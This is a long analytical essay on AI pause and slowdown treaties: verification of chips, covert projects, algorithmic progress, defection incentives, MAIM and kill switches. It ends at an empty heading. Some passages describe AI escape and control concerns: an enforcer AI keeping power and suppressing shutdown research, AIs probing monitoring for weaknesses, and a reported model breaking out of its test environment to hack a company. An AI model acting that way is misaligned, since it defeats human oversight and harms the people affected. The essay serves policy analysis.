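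The appeal of an AI enforcer is that it would not need anyone's continuing consent. A treaty lasts only while its members keep choosing to obey it, and each new government has to make that choice again. An AI with the goal of upholding the rules, and enough power to enforce them, would keep them in place through elections, wars and changes of mind.

The same power makes the plan circular. The delay is meant to give people time to learn how to align an AI they cannot overpower. An AI that could detect and stop every secret project on Earth would itself be very hard to overpower, so a mistake in its goals might be permanent. Its makers would have to align it before switching it on, using knowledge the delay was supposed to provide. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a superintelligence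 that is reliably friendly to people.

Much would have to go right for an AI to have all of these components. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in control, so getting an AI to reliably give up its power on schedule would already be an impressive feat of alignment. The instructions also conflict. A better method of correcting or shutting down the Nanny would count as a technology that hinders it, so if the Nanny followed its instructions literally, it might suppress the research people needed to replace it.

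Goertzel admits that the Nanny would be risky, but replies that it may be a necessary evil because unrestrained technology might be worse. Enforcing a few prohibitions is also simpler than working out what is good for humanity and providing it, which may be why the objection covers only "most" of the problems. But describing the goal is only part of alignment. Developers would still have to make sure that the system had adopted the goal and would keep it under pressure, which is as hard for a simple goal as for a complicated one.

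The objection is weaker if the delay serves the wider aim of deciding what a superintelligence should do, because researchers who had already solved alignment could build an enforcer that people trusted. The Nanny suits that aim better than the one most supporters of a pause have in mind. However, an enforcer able to delay superintelligence could also prevent people from ever ending the delay.

Until alignment is solved, AI could play a smaller role, searching power records and satellite images for hidden data centres and reporting to human inspectors, who would decide what to do. A mistake by such a system might send inspectors to the wrong building or let a covert project go unnoticed, but people could still correct it. This arrangement would lack the AI Nanny's main advantage, because enforcement would again depend on governments' willingness to act on what the inspectors found.

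## Would hidden projects or better algorithms defeat the limits?

Inspectors can enforce a limit only on something they can find, and chips are the easiest part of advanced AI development to find. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity, whereas a new training method can be sent by email and a researcher can work from home. Almost every proposed regime therefore begins with compute.

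### Why governments would start with the chips

Only a few companies design or make AI chips. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, they are all in the United States, China or places where one of the two has strong influence. The two governments could order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. American export controls already do part of this, and a deal would tighten the rules and let China join the auditing.

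The chips are also housed in conspicuous places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, describes warehouses that use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. It lists a Microsoft centre from 2021 with a capacity of 48 megawatts and another, planned for 2028, with 2,263 megawatts, about 47 times as much.

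Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds such sites through news reports and satellite images, studies building permits and company disclosures, and then estimates each site's power capacity, compute and cost. The group does this without the right to enter any of the buildings, so a government with its own satellites and intelligence services should be able to do at least as well. But most of the owners are not trying to hide their sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one verification method among several, which seems about right.

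Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies, though he called the figure somewhat uncertain. If it is roughly correct, inspectors can ignore laptops and the small servers of start-ups and still cover nearly all of that compute.

### What inspectors can do now, and what engineers still have to build

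Verification involves finding the chips and then checking what they do. Finding them requires little new technology. Each government would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and visit the sites. Scher and colleagues would add power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblower protection and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects.

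Checking what the chips do is harder, because a banned training run could use only a small share of a large data centre's computing. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 10,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, or 26 times the threshold at which the treaty bans a training run. To rule out a banned run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month's work, or more than 99.6 per cent with 100,000 chips. They are unlikely to reach that accuracy with occasional visits and a company's own logs.

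Designers of these regimes therefore want equipment that can detect whether a chip is serving customers or training a model. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for them. Better mechanisms would allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections. Alexander says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organisations that work on it, so he knows the field but also has some stake in its success.

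| Method | What it would show | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and power use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how much compute they hold | In use |
| Manufacturers' sales records | Where the chips went | The records exist, but no joint US–China audit does |
| Inspectors on site | Whether the declared chips are there, and something of what they do | Feasible once both governments agree |
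| Equipment that limits an existing data centre to serving customers | That nobody is using the site for a large training run | Nobody has built it at scale |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips | What the chips are doing, without constant visits | Still to be developed |

Existing methods are enough for a crude halt in which most AI chips are switched off. A slowdown that keeps the data centres busy needs the methods in the last two rows of the table. Scher and colleagues also warn that verification gets harder with delay, because chips may spread to more places and more companies may learn to make them.

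### How far could a hidden project get?

*AI 2040* estimates that governments could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the estimate relies on giant data centres being hard to hide and on customer records leading investigators to most of the other chips. Both governments would have to open those records and keep them accurate. *AI 2040* then assumes the worst case for the remaining 1.5 per cent, in which a government has gathered them into one secret military project. It calculates that this project would still need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The scenario and its supplements have been revised repeatedly, as late as 23 September 2026 according to the Japanese website Timewell, so the figures may change.

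In the scenario's story of a covert Chinese project, the deal takes full effect in 2030, when the companies working openly are about a year from superintelligence. The covert project reaches it in about 2044. One reader was baffled that a hidden project would need over ten years to do one year's work. One of the scenario's writers answered that the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The hidden project therefore has about 1/200 of the compute used for AI research at that time.

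How much this slows it depends on how strongly progress depends on compute. Suppose that a project with a fraction *s* of the compute moves at *s*ᵃ times the speed. If the open companies need one year, the hidden project needs 200ᵃ years:

- with *a* = 1, so that half the compute means half the speed, it needs 200 years;
- with *a* = ½, it needs 14 years;
- with *a* = ¼, it needs a little under 4 years;
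- with *a* = 0, so that compute makes no difference, it needs one year, like everyone else.

*AI 2040* uses a more detailed model, but its estimate of 14 years is about what this one gives for *a* = ½. If AI progress depended somewhat less on compute, the estimate would fall from "more than a decade" to about four years. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the paper's assumptions about what drives AI progress, which are much less certain than its count of the chips.

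The estimate also assumes that few new methods leak to the hidden project, which is one reason Plan A aims to improve AI through larger training runs. It does not account for the chance that the project is discovered. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks spies would be more than 70 per cent likely to uncover a project with 100,000 chips. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors. Those lie detectors are a forecast, so governments should not count on having them when they sign an agreement.

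Under a slowdown, the open stock of chips would grow while the hidden stock did not, because new chips would come from monitored factories. If the open stock doubled every year for five years, a hidden 1.5 per cent would shrink to about 0.05 per cent of the total, whereas under a halt it would stay near 1.5 per cent. But a shrinking share protects only against being overtaken, since the hidden project would still have as many chips as before. If the danger is that anybody at all builds a superintelligence nobody can control, the number of chips matters more than the share. Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that a hidden project should pose little threat for a couple of years but could do "all sorts of things" over decades.

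### If a small project could do it quickly, a large one could do it faster

Kokotajlo has an answer for people who find the estimate too optimistic. If a hidden project with a tiny share of the compute could reach superintelligence in two years, then without a deal the open projects, which have vastly more compute, would probably get there in a few months. Any reason to fear the hidden project is therefore also a reason to fear the race that the deal is meant to stop. If instead compute matters so much that the race would be slow, hidden projects are too weak to worry about and the regime is fairly easy to enforce.

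The model above is consistent with his view. If the hidden project needs two years with a two-hundredth of the open projects' compute, the open projects need about seven weeks when *a* = ½ and about six months when *a* = ¼.

This is a strong argument against the claim that hidden projects make a deal pointless and a race therefore better, because the deal lasts longer than the race in either case. But a regime can be better than a race without being stable. If a hidden project could succeed in two years, the deal would have lasted two years instead of the race's seven weeks, and it would still have collapsed long before the end of the decade that Plan A sets aside for alignment.

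The argument also considers only how much time a deal would buy, not who would win. A company that many people were watching would probably win an open race, whereas the winner under a failed deal would be a secret military project that violated its government's commitments. Two years of warning might be worth less than it sounds if it ended that way. Kokotajlo could reply that the open projects would be far ahead of the hidden one for most of that time and could build defences. That is plausible under a slowdown, but less so under a halt.

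Finally, limits on compute work only if compute makes a difference. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. In that case, *a* would be close to zero, large projects would have little advantage over small ones, and limits on compute would gain hardly any time compared with a race. Another participant thinks this unlikely because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so most new methods help only developers with many chips. This disagreement matters more than whether inspectors can trace 97 or 98.5 per cent of the chips.

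### The arithmetic of better algorithms

Better algorithms loosen a limit on compute even if nobody cheats. Suppose that a regime permits training runs of *C* operations and that a dangerous system would need 1,000 times as many with today's methods. The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If efficiency grows *g*-fold every year, then after *t* years a run of *C* operations achieves what *C* × *g*ᵗ would have achieved at the start. The limit stops working when *g*ᵗ reaches 1,000, which happens after

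*t* = ln(1000) / ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues used an estimate in their treaty that makes *g* about 3. Work by Epoch AI and MIRI in December 2025 supports higher values, and the table includes 6 and 16. The last row shows what a regime could gain if it almost stopped algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Years until a 1,000-fold margin is gone | Years if regulators halve the speed of progress |
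|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.3 | 26 | 53 |

A regime gains much more from slowing research than from starting with a stricter limit. Tightening the limit so that a dangerous system needs 10,000 times the permitted compute instead of 1,000 would add only 2.1 years at *g* = 3 and ten months at *g* = 16.

Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep up, but only for a while. At *g* = 3, the threshold in MIRI's draft would have to fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. The ban would then start at the size of run that hobbyists can now do under the draft without reporting it. At *g* = 16, the threshold would have to fall that far in 20 months.

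Progress under a real regime might be slower than these estimates, which come from years when developers had ever more chips for experiments and small models could learn from the outputs of larger ones. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese developers have benefited a good deal from learning from American models this way. Under a halt, there would be no stronger model to learn from. New methods would also do little for runs below the limit if most of them work only at large scale.

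However, AI systems doing alignment research during Plan A's slowdown would probably come across training methods that need less compute. The members could forbid the systems to look for such methods, but would still have to decide what to do with any they came across.

Better chips add to the problem because they let a small group perform more operations for the same money, even though they don't loosen a limit that counts operations. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, expects that a model which now needs a city-sized data centre may one day need only the hardware of a university department. Once that is true of a dangerous model, no government can verify that another is keeping to the deal, because anyone might own that much hardware. He thinks cheap measures could delay this point, but preventing it could take authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown. This is one reason he wants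 Plan A to finish its work within a decade or two.

### Could anyone slow the research down?

The critic who imagined an American agency struggling with an Indian company's data-preparation trick doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. An agency can hardly more than double its staff in a year, and many of those staff would be busy with other complaints about AI. The companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage.

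If the critic is right, the last column of the table is the best that regulators can achieve. Twelve years at *g* = 3 would be enough for Plan A's timetable, but five years at *g* = 16 would not. To bring *g* down to 1.3, regulators would have to slow progress about fourfold if it starts at 3, and more than tenfold if it starts at 16. The twofold slowdown is a guess from one person's experience of how governments work, but a defender of a long halt needs a reason to expect one several times larger.

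A ban on research might achieve more than case-by-case regulation. The commenter who fears an efficient algorithm would penalize sharing discoveries, restrict advanced work to people with security clearances, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a list of what governments would need for this kind of control. Like MIRI's treaty, it includes tracking researchers and defining which research is dangerous. It also includes monitoring the researchers' computers and making sure that AI models refuse to help with the forbidden work.

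This inspection is much more intrusive than counting chips, because it would register people and what they are thinking about rather than companies and buildings. Both governments would also keep whatever their cleared researchers discovered, and the commenter did not claim that anything would then stop either from running a superintelligence in secret. On this view, an efficient algorithm known only to Washington and Beijing would still have a 95 per cent chance of leading to human extinction within three years. The ban is worth having only because it would delay the discovery, which may be a good trade for someone who thinks alignment is solvable in ten years.

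### Secrecy or publication?

Plan A would instead publish nearly all frontier research. It predicts that this would slow the search for new methods, because a company that has to give its discoveries away cannot earn much from them. When a commenter pointed out that free goods tend to be in short supply, the AI Futures Project team replied that this was the intention.

Critics reasonably object that publishing a method removes only part of the reward for developing it, because the company that has it first can profit before others catch up. Publishing may even help companies attract talent. According to one commenter, a podcast interviewer argued that researchers like to publish, and that DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to allow this in order to hire them. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found this compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.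 Companies might also turn to methods that rivals cannot use without the same private data or special hardware.

History also supports the critics. The commenter who wants a research ban points out that Google published the transformer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. If free exchange has driven most progress in AI, making it compulsory seems unlikely to slow that progress. The AI Futures Project could reply that Google's researchers published by choice, when the company had less to lose. Compulsory sharing spreads advances but also weakens the incentive to pursue them, and it is hard to tell in advance which effect is larger.

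Suppose companies keep their research secret, but half of each year's improvement, measured on the table's logarithmic scale, still leaks to a hidden project. At *g* = 3, the hidden project then becomes √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient every year. If companies publish everything, the hidden project gets the full improvement, so publication would have to halve the speed of research just to leave the project no better off than under secrecy. If only a quarter leaks, publication would have to slow research to a quarter of its speed.

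Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would assume Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. If nearly everything leaks anyway, publication gives a rival government almost nothing new, while still helping safety research and public scrutiny. But it also gives new information to people who have no intelligence service. A commenter worries that people could use newly published techniques to make the models they have already downloaded dangerously capable. Kokotajlo's assumption is also about today's companies, whose security a government could improve.

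Publication is also irreversible. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion sees plausible arguments both for openness and for much tighter security, and concludes that governments should prefer the policy they can change later. If secrecy turns out to be a mistake, they can publish a secret method next year. This is a good reason to begin with the compromise in which companies disclose how they test and align their models but keep secret the methods that make training cheaper, although it will often be hard to tell the two apart.

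One commenter in the same discussion instead proposes leaving algorithms alone and restricting the supply of chips far more severely than Plan A does. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage would slow them without anyone having to judge which ideas are dangerous. The commenter thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. With a 1,000-fold margin, a limit lasts 15 years if *g* is below about 1.6 and 30 years if it is below about 1.26. To reach those values, the shortage would have to make progress 2.4 to 4.8 times slower than the lowest estimate in use today. That is possible if most important ideas need large experiments, but very unlikely if a few people with a modest cluster can find them.

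## Why would rival states keep to the limits, and what happens if one stops?

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is keeping to a limit on chips or training, but they can't make either government want to comply or make the injured side respond to a breach. The United States and China therefore need reasons to comply with an agreement even when they distrust each other, and even after the technology, the leaders and the balance of power have changed.

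### When does it pay to defect?

Consider a government that is deciding whether to *defect*, which here means secretly breaking the agreement to reach superintelligence first. Let R be the value of abiding by the limits. If the government defects, the other parties stop it with probability q and impose a penalty S. If nobody stops it, it loses control of its AI with probability p and suffers a loss L. Otherwise it wins a prize W. The government abides if

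R > (1 − q)[(1 − p)W − pL] − qS.

The right-hand side is the expected value of defecting. Suppose R = 20, W = 100, L = 500 and S = 50, and a defector has an even chance of being stopped, so q = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If a government is certain it could control a superintelligence, p = 0 and defection is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. This is more than 20, so the government defects. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control, p = 0.1 and an unhindered attempt is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Defection is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 50 = −5, so the government keeps to the limits.

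Fear of losing control can substitute for fear of being stopped in keeping a state to the limits, and vice versa. The table shows this with R, W, L and S held fixed.

| Chance that others stop a defector (q) | Chance of losing control (p) above which the government abides |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% |
| 25% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 54% or more | Abides even if p = 0 |

Kokotajlo puts p above one half under present conditions. At that estimate, defection is worth less than −200 even if nobody tries to prevent it. But leaders will act on their own estimates of p, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably don't take the danger very seriously yet. They might after more incidents like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

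He also argues that AI gives governments more reason for restraint than nuclear weapons did. A superintelligence might escape its owners or help one of them become a dictator, whereas a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to go off by accident and a president can't use one to win a power struggle at home. Soldiers, officials and employees of AI companies therefore have reason to fear their own side's victory, and a model with a single decision-maker leaves out that fear.

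Progress on alignment therefore makes the regime less stable. If research during the interim period cuts p from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while q stays at 0.5, the value of defection rises from −5 to 22, and a government that used to keep to the limits now defects. A regime meant to give alignment research time would have to enforce its limits more strictly as the research succeeded, or change them by agreement before any government was tempted to break them.

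Suspicion can also undo an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep. Suppose a rival's victory is worth −100 to the government, and there is a chance r that the rival is already cheating and will win if the government does nothing. Abiding is now worth 20(1 − r) − 100r, or 20 − 120r. If defection is still worth −5, the government abides only while r is below about 21 per cent. The deal can therefore fail even if neither side wants superintelligence, as long as each thinks it fairly likely that the other has started building it.

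### When one breach could end the game

Game theorists usually explain cooperation between rivals by the fact that they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year by cooperating. A state that cheats gains 5 in the first year, but its rival then retaliates and both get only 1 a year from then on. Over ten years, a state gets 30 by cooperating and 14 (5 + 9) by cheating. Neither state has to trust the other, because the losses in later years outweigh the gain from cheating once.

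If a breach gives the cheater a superintelligence that nobody can resist, the victim cannot retaliate later. Deterrence then has to work before the breach succeeds, which is why the model includes a penalty only for defectors who are stopped in time. The threat of later retaliation keeps some force if superintelligence takes years to turn into military power, or if several countries are close behind the leader. The second condition is one more reason for Plan A to favor spreading AI widely.

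Cheating might benefit a state even without a final victory. In the discussion *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a pseudonymous contributor to the AI group Anima Labs, argues that a secret weapon of mass destruction does little for its owner, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. A secret AI, however, can be useful every day in research, forecasting or politics. This contrast is sound, so a cheater need not wait for superintelligence to benefit. In the same discussion, antra doubts that rules on training could last more than three or four years before somebody defected, though that figure is a guess made in casual conversation.

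Fear may also add less stability than it does in the model, because frightened governments would agree on a lower capability ceiling, and each would still gain by going slightly above it. A small step is less dangerous than a leap to superintelligence and harder to detect. Suppose it wins 60 instead of 100, carries a 1 per cent chance of losing control, and has a 20 per cent chance of being stopped. It is then worth 0.8 × (0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 500) − 0.2 × 50, or about 34, which is more than the 20 from abiding. If the governments lower the ceiling, they face the same calculation at the new level.

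This objection is most serious where a small advance would bring a large advantage, as it might just below superintelligence. Far below that level, a slightly better model brings mainly commercial advantages, which may be too small to justify risking the agreement. So the objection applies more to a ceiling at top-expert level than to a halt near today's systems.

Transparency is only a partial answer, because it doesn't affect a project that nobody knows about. If companies published what their training data centres were doing, as Plan A proposes, rivals would quickly notice a small excess. In the example, raising the chance of being stopped from 20 to 50 per cent cuts the value of the step from 34 to about 2. Rivals could also copy a published method, which would reduce the prize. If the prize fell from 60 to 30 and the chance of being stopped stayed at 20 per cent, the step would be worth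 about 10, and the government would keep to the limits.

The other answer is that keeping commitments makes further commitments easier to keep. Kokotajlo expects the reasons for staying in the deal to grow every year, because more of each economy would depend on it. He pictures something closer to a wartime alliance than an ordinary treaty, with hundreds of American and Chinese officials talking constantly about what each country was doing, much as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War while their governments spied on each other. Such contact, and each year without a breach, would lower the suspicion r. But the contact wouldn't catch a government that complied only until it was ready to win, and a record of compliance under one leader is weak evidence about the next.

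### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might also restrain one another without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage others could never overcome, so capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival. Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage" regime follows the same logic.

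Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* describes an escalation ladder of threatened actions, from espionage to physical attacks on data centres. A state could first find out what its rival was training, then damage the training run or the power supply, and bomb the site only if everything else failed.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could still strike back. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM does not rest on retaliation, because a country threatened by a superintelligence has to wreck the project before it is finished. In the model, MAIM therefore works almost entirely through q, the chance that the others stop a defector. If a defector does not fear losing control (p = 0) and would face no further penalty if its project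 failed (S = 0), the others need more than an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If p = 0.1, they need more than 50 per cent.

Longterm Wiki reports three worries about this kind of deterrence from critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The first is detection, since a breakthrough in training may look like any other week's work in a data centre, whereas a missile launch is visible on radar. The second is that the red lines are unclear. AI improves in small steps, and no particular step marks the point at which a state should attack, so a government may wait too long or attack a harmless project. The third is escalation, because cyberattacks and bombing could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

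*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measures that partly answer each objection. States would give one another some visibility into their data centres, which helps with detection. They would explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that a rival knew what its actions would provoke and an uncertain government could choose a mild response. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Defenders of MAIM also reply that it describes a situation that already exists, and that states can build cooperation and verification on it.

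States would probably threaten a project that frightened them even without a formal theory of deterrence, but the threats might not keep the peace for long. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that a government mistook a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacked, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 40 per cent. The measures that would reduce this danger also require considerable agreement between the rivals. A government that lets its enemy inspect its data centres has already accepted the hardest part of a verified deal, so it would have little reason not to seek the rest.

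### Data centres as hostages

Plan A contains a more deliberate version of the same idea, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. Plan A recommends using two methods for this.

One option is to build a kill switch into the chips. American chips would work only while they kept receiving a coded message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country would stop sending the messages, and the other's chips would shut down without any use of force.

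The other method is for people who don't trust the electronics. The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. In a crisis, each country could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips first, so neither country would have them. He prefers this to missile strikes on data centres outside Washington, which could easily lead to a world war. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson adds that chip factories and robots would have to be in special zones that the rival could destroy, because otherwise the defector could soon rebuild.

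The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo thinks some would welcome the jobs, money and influence, and that it doesn't matter if Canada refuses as long as another suitable country accepts. A host would have considerable influence because it too could seize or destroy the data centres. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario treats these countries as convenient locations and overlooks their own interests. He also doubts that vulnerable data centres would make anyone safer. Nuclear submarines can survive a first strike and wait, but a country that expected to lose its data centres would be under pressure to use them or to strike first.

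Kokotajlo wants destruction to bring a heavy loss to the country that orders it. If the loss were small, governments would threaten destruction over tariffs. If destruction were impossible, a country could start an intelligence explosion and nobody could stop it. Disputes more serious than tariffs but less serious than an intelligence explosion would be left to ordinary diplomacy.

In a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the blogger 1a3orn replies that the deal contains hardly any procedure for settling such arguments. Trade agreements set up panels and rules so that disputes do not turn into contests of strength. Plan A leaves the two presidents to bargain and threaten with both economies at stake, and 1a3orn asks whether this amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A procedure that both countries would accept is also hard to design, because each would refuse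 to give anyone else the deciding vote.

1a3orn sees a further danger in the lack of a clear alarm. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but a panel of experts who often disagree would have to judge whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Leaders would therefore expect the weapon to be used for other reasons too. China might destroy everyone's chips if its own economy depended on them less, or an unstable American president might do so on a whim. Kokotajlo answered that his group had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better structure, and still considers the loose version a significant improvement on having no deal. His answer is fair if the alternative is a race, but it doesn't address the objection that a government would have to accept a definite new danger to its economy to reduce an uncertain one, and might refuse.

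### Would a government carry out the threat?

Davidson's main objection is that the injured country may decide not to retaliate. The fear of a counterattack that stops countries from attacking first under nuclear deterrence would here discourage them from punishing a cheater. If the United States breaks the deal and China destroys American data centres in response, China will lose its own in return, so it has good reason to leave them alone and start racing instead.

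In the model, China retaliates only if it expects more harm from the breach than from losing its own data centres. If a disaster would do China 500 units of harm and its data centres are worth 10, it retaliates when it sees more than a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If most of the economy runs on AI and the data centres, factories and robots are worth 200, it retaliates only above 40 per cent. The threat therefore becomes less believable as the economy grows, even as the chips it is meant to control become more dangerous. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger lobbying against destroying most of the physical economy.

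Retaliation might not restore the balance. Both countries would keep their older chips in storage, beyond the other's reach. According to Davidson, in the scenario's 2040 America has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, but America has 80 per cent of the stored chips and China has 8 per cent. If China destroyed all the other chips, its compute would fall from a bit over half of America's to a tenth. The defector might also have copied its model weights and new methods to a safe place before the data centres were hit. 1a3orn fears that China would gain from destroying the chips, but judging by Davidson's figures, it would lose. Which view is right depends on whether compute or ordinary industry matters more afterwards, which a government is unlikely to know in advance.

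An intelligence explosion might finish within days, so a government that deliberated for a week could be too late. Cheaters could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, or send troops to defend their data centres. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for such weaknesses, and keeping a country's armed forces away from its own data centres. The arrangement gets even harder with more than two leading powers. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to rely on China to stop Europe, and China and Europe might cheat together.

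Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might fail, and he described to 80,000 Hours how that could happen. In his scenario, a new president takes office after several years and favours faster AI, alignment research has made real progress, and American companies say they see a safe way to superintelligence. Other governments are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo argues that if those governments really expected a catastrophe or an American conquest, they would destroy the chips. If they don't, they must think things will probably go well, and the world has at least had several extra years to examine the evidence.

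This answers the objection that the threat is empty, because a threat can deter the worst breaches without covering every breach. But it depends on governments judging the danger about right. Kokotajlo himself says his greatest worry is poor judgement by regulators, and in his example the same mistake that lets the American project start also keeps its rivals from stopping it. The extra years also have a drawback, because the race would by then run on far more chips.

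Davidson mentions that states could make the threat certain by programming very reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. A cheater could then no longer hope that its rival would back down. But if such a system raised a false alarm in only 1 per cent of years, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of destroying most of the world's economy by mistake within ten years. Governments would also have to give AI that decision before they had finished learning how to trust it.

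### Holding back algorithms or holding back chips

Plan A lets compute grow but limits new methods. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. In the scenario, the stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, a race that broke out in 2033 would run 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a race in 2040 about 600 times as fast. Progress that would take a year in the 2030 race would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

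Companies could study new methods as long as they published them, and the Consortium would forbid the dangerous ones. These forbidden methods would also accumulate, and a defector could put them all to use at once.

How fast the race would be depends on the same unknown that determines how dangerous hidden projects are. That unknown is the exponent a in the earlier assumption that a project with x times the compute works xᵃ times as fast. The next table compares a race that would have lasted one year in 2030 with a hidden project that has 1/200 of the compute used for AI research at that time.

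| Value of a | Time the hidden project needs | Length of the race if the deal breaks down in 2033 | Length if it breaks down in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (fivefold speed for tenfold compute) | 41 years | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 0.25 | Just under 4 years | 4 months | 5 weeks |

No value of *a* makes both hidden projects and a race after a broken deal small dangers. If compute matters a lot, hidden projects are weak, but a broken deal leads to a very fast race. If it matters little, the race is less sudden, but a small hidden project can succeed within a few years. Plan A's defenders rely on a fairly high value when they dismiss covert projects, so they have to take Davidson's warning about the race seriously.

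The shortest times in the table are probably too short. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some experiments take a week to give a result, no matter how many chips a developer has. If a tenth of the year's work were spent on such waiting, the race would take at least about five weeks. That would still be too little time for a parliament to act, though perhaps enough for a president who had prepared.

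Whether this makes the deal a bad idea depends on how dangerous the ordinary race is. Friedman reports that the scenario's own analysis gives a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. A simple calculation can assume that every such case ends in a much faster race, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the deal holds. For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent in an ordinary race and 30 per cent in a much faster one, the deal raises the total risk from 10 to 17 per cent. With estimates of 60 and 70 per cent, the deal lowers it from 60 to 36 per cent.

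Davidson would reverse the plan, banning new chips and chip factories while methods improve slowly. If that deal broke down, companies could start building again, but new factories and data centres would take years. The race would still be faster than in 2030, because better methods would have made the existing chips more productive, but nobody would have a hundred times as many chips waiting to be switched on.

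Much of the case for Plan A's order is about alignment. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable words, but a shortage would draw them towards *neuralese*, which is reasoning in strings of numbers that may be more efficient but that people can't read. This fits Kokotajlo's wider preference for larger models over new designs. New methods also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and a reader of the Forethought newsletter adds that they are less predictable and harder to govern. One new way of learning from very little data could upset the arrangement.

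Davidson is unsure which order is safer, but he would start by limiting chips because that choice is easier to reverse. If the new methods turned out to be hard to align, governments could permit more data centres. If they had instead started with Plan A and then found they couldn't detect cheating or destroy chips quickly, they would have to tear down data centres and factories that people depended on. Kokotajlo would be very happy with this variant, though it conflicts with his point that nobody can uninvent a method.

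Both are right about what is hard to undo. A government can physically destroy a data centre but may find it politically impossible, and nobody can control an algorithm once it is published. Davidson's order looks better if governments would never use the kill switches, and Plan A's looks better if they would. Given the evidence about lobbying and economic cost, doubting that they would seems the more reasonable starting point, which favours at least slowing the growth of compute, even if governments don't stop it.

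### Countries that stay outside

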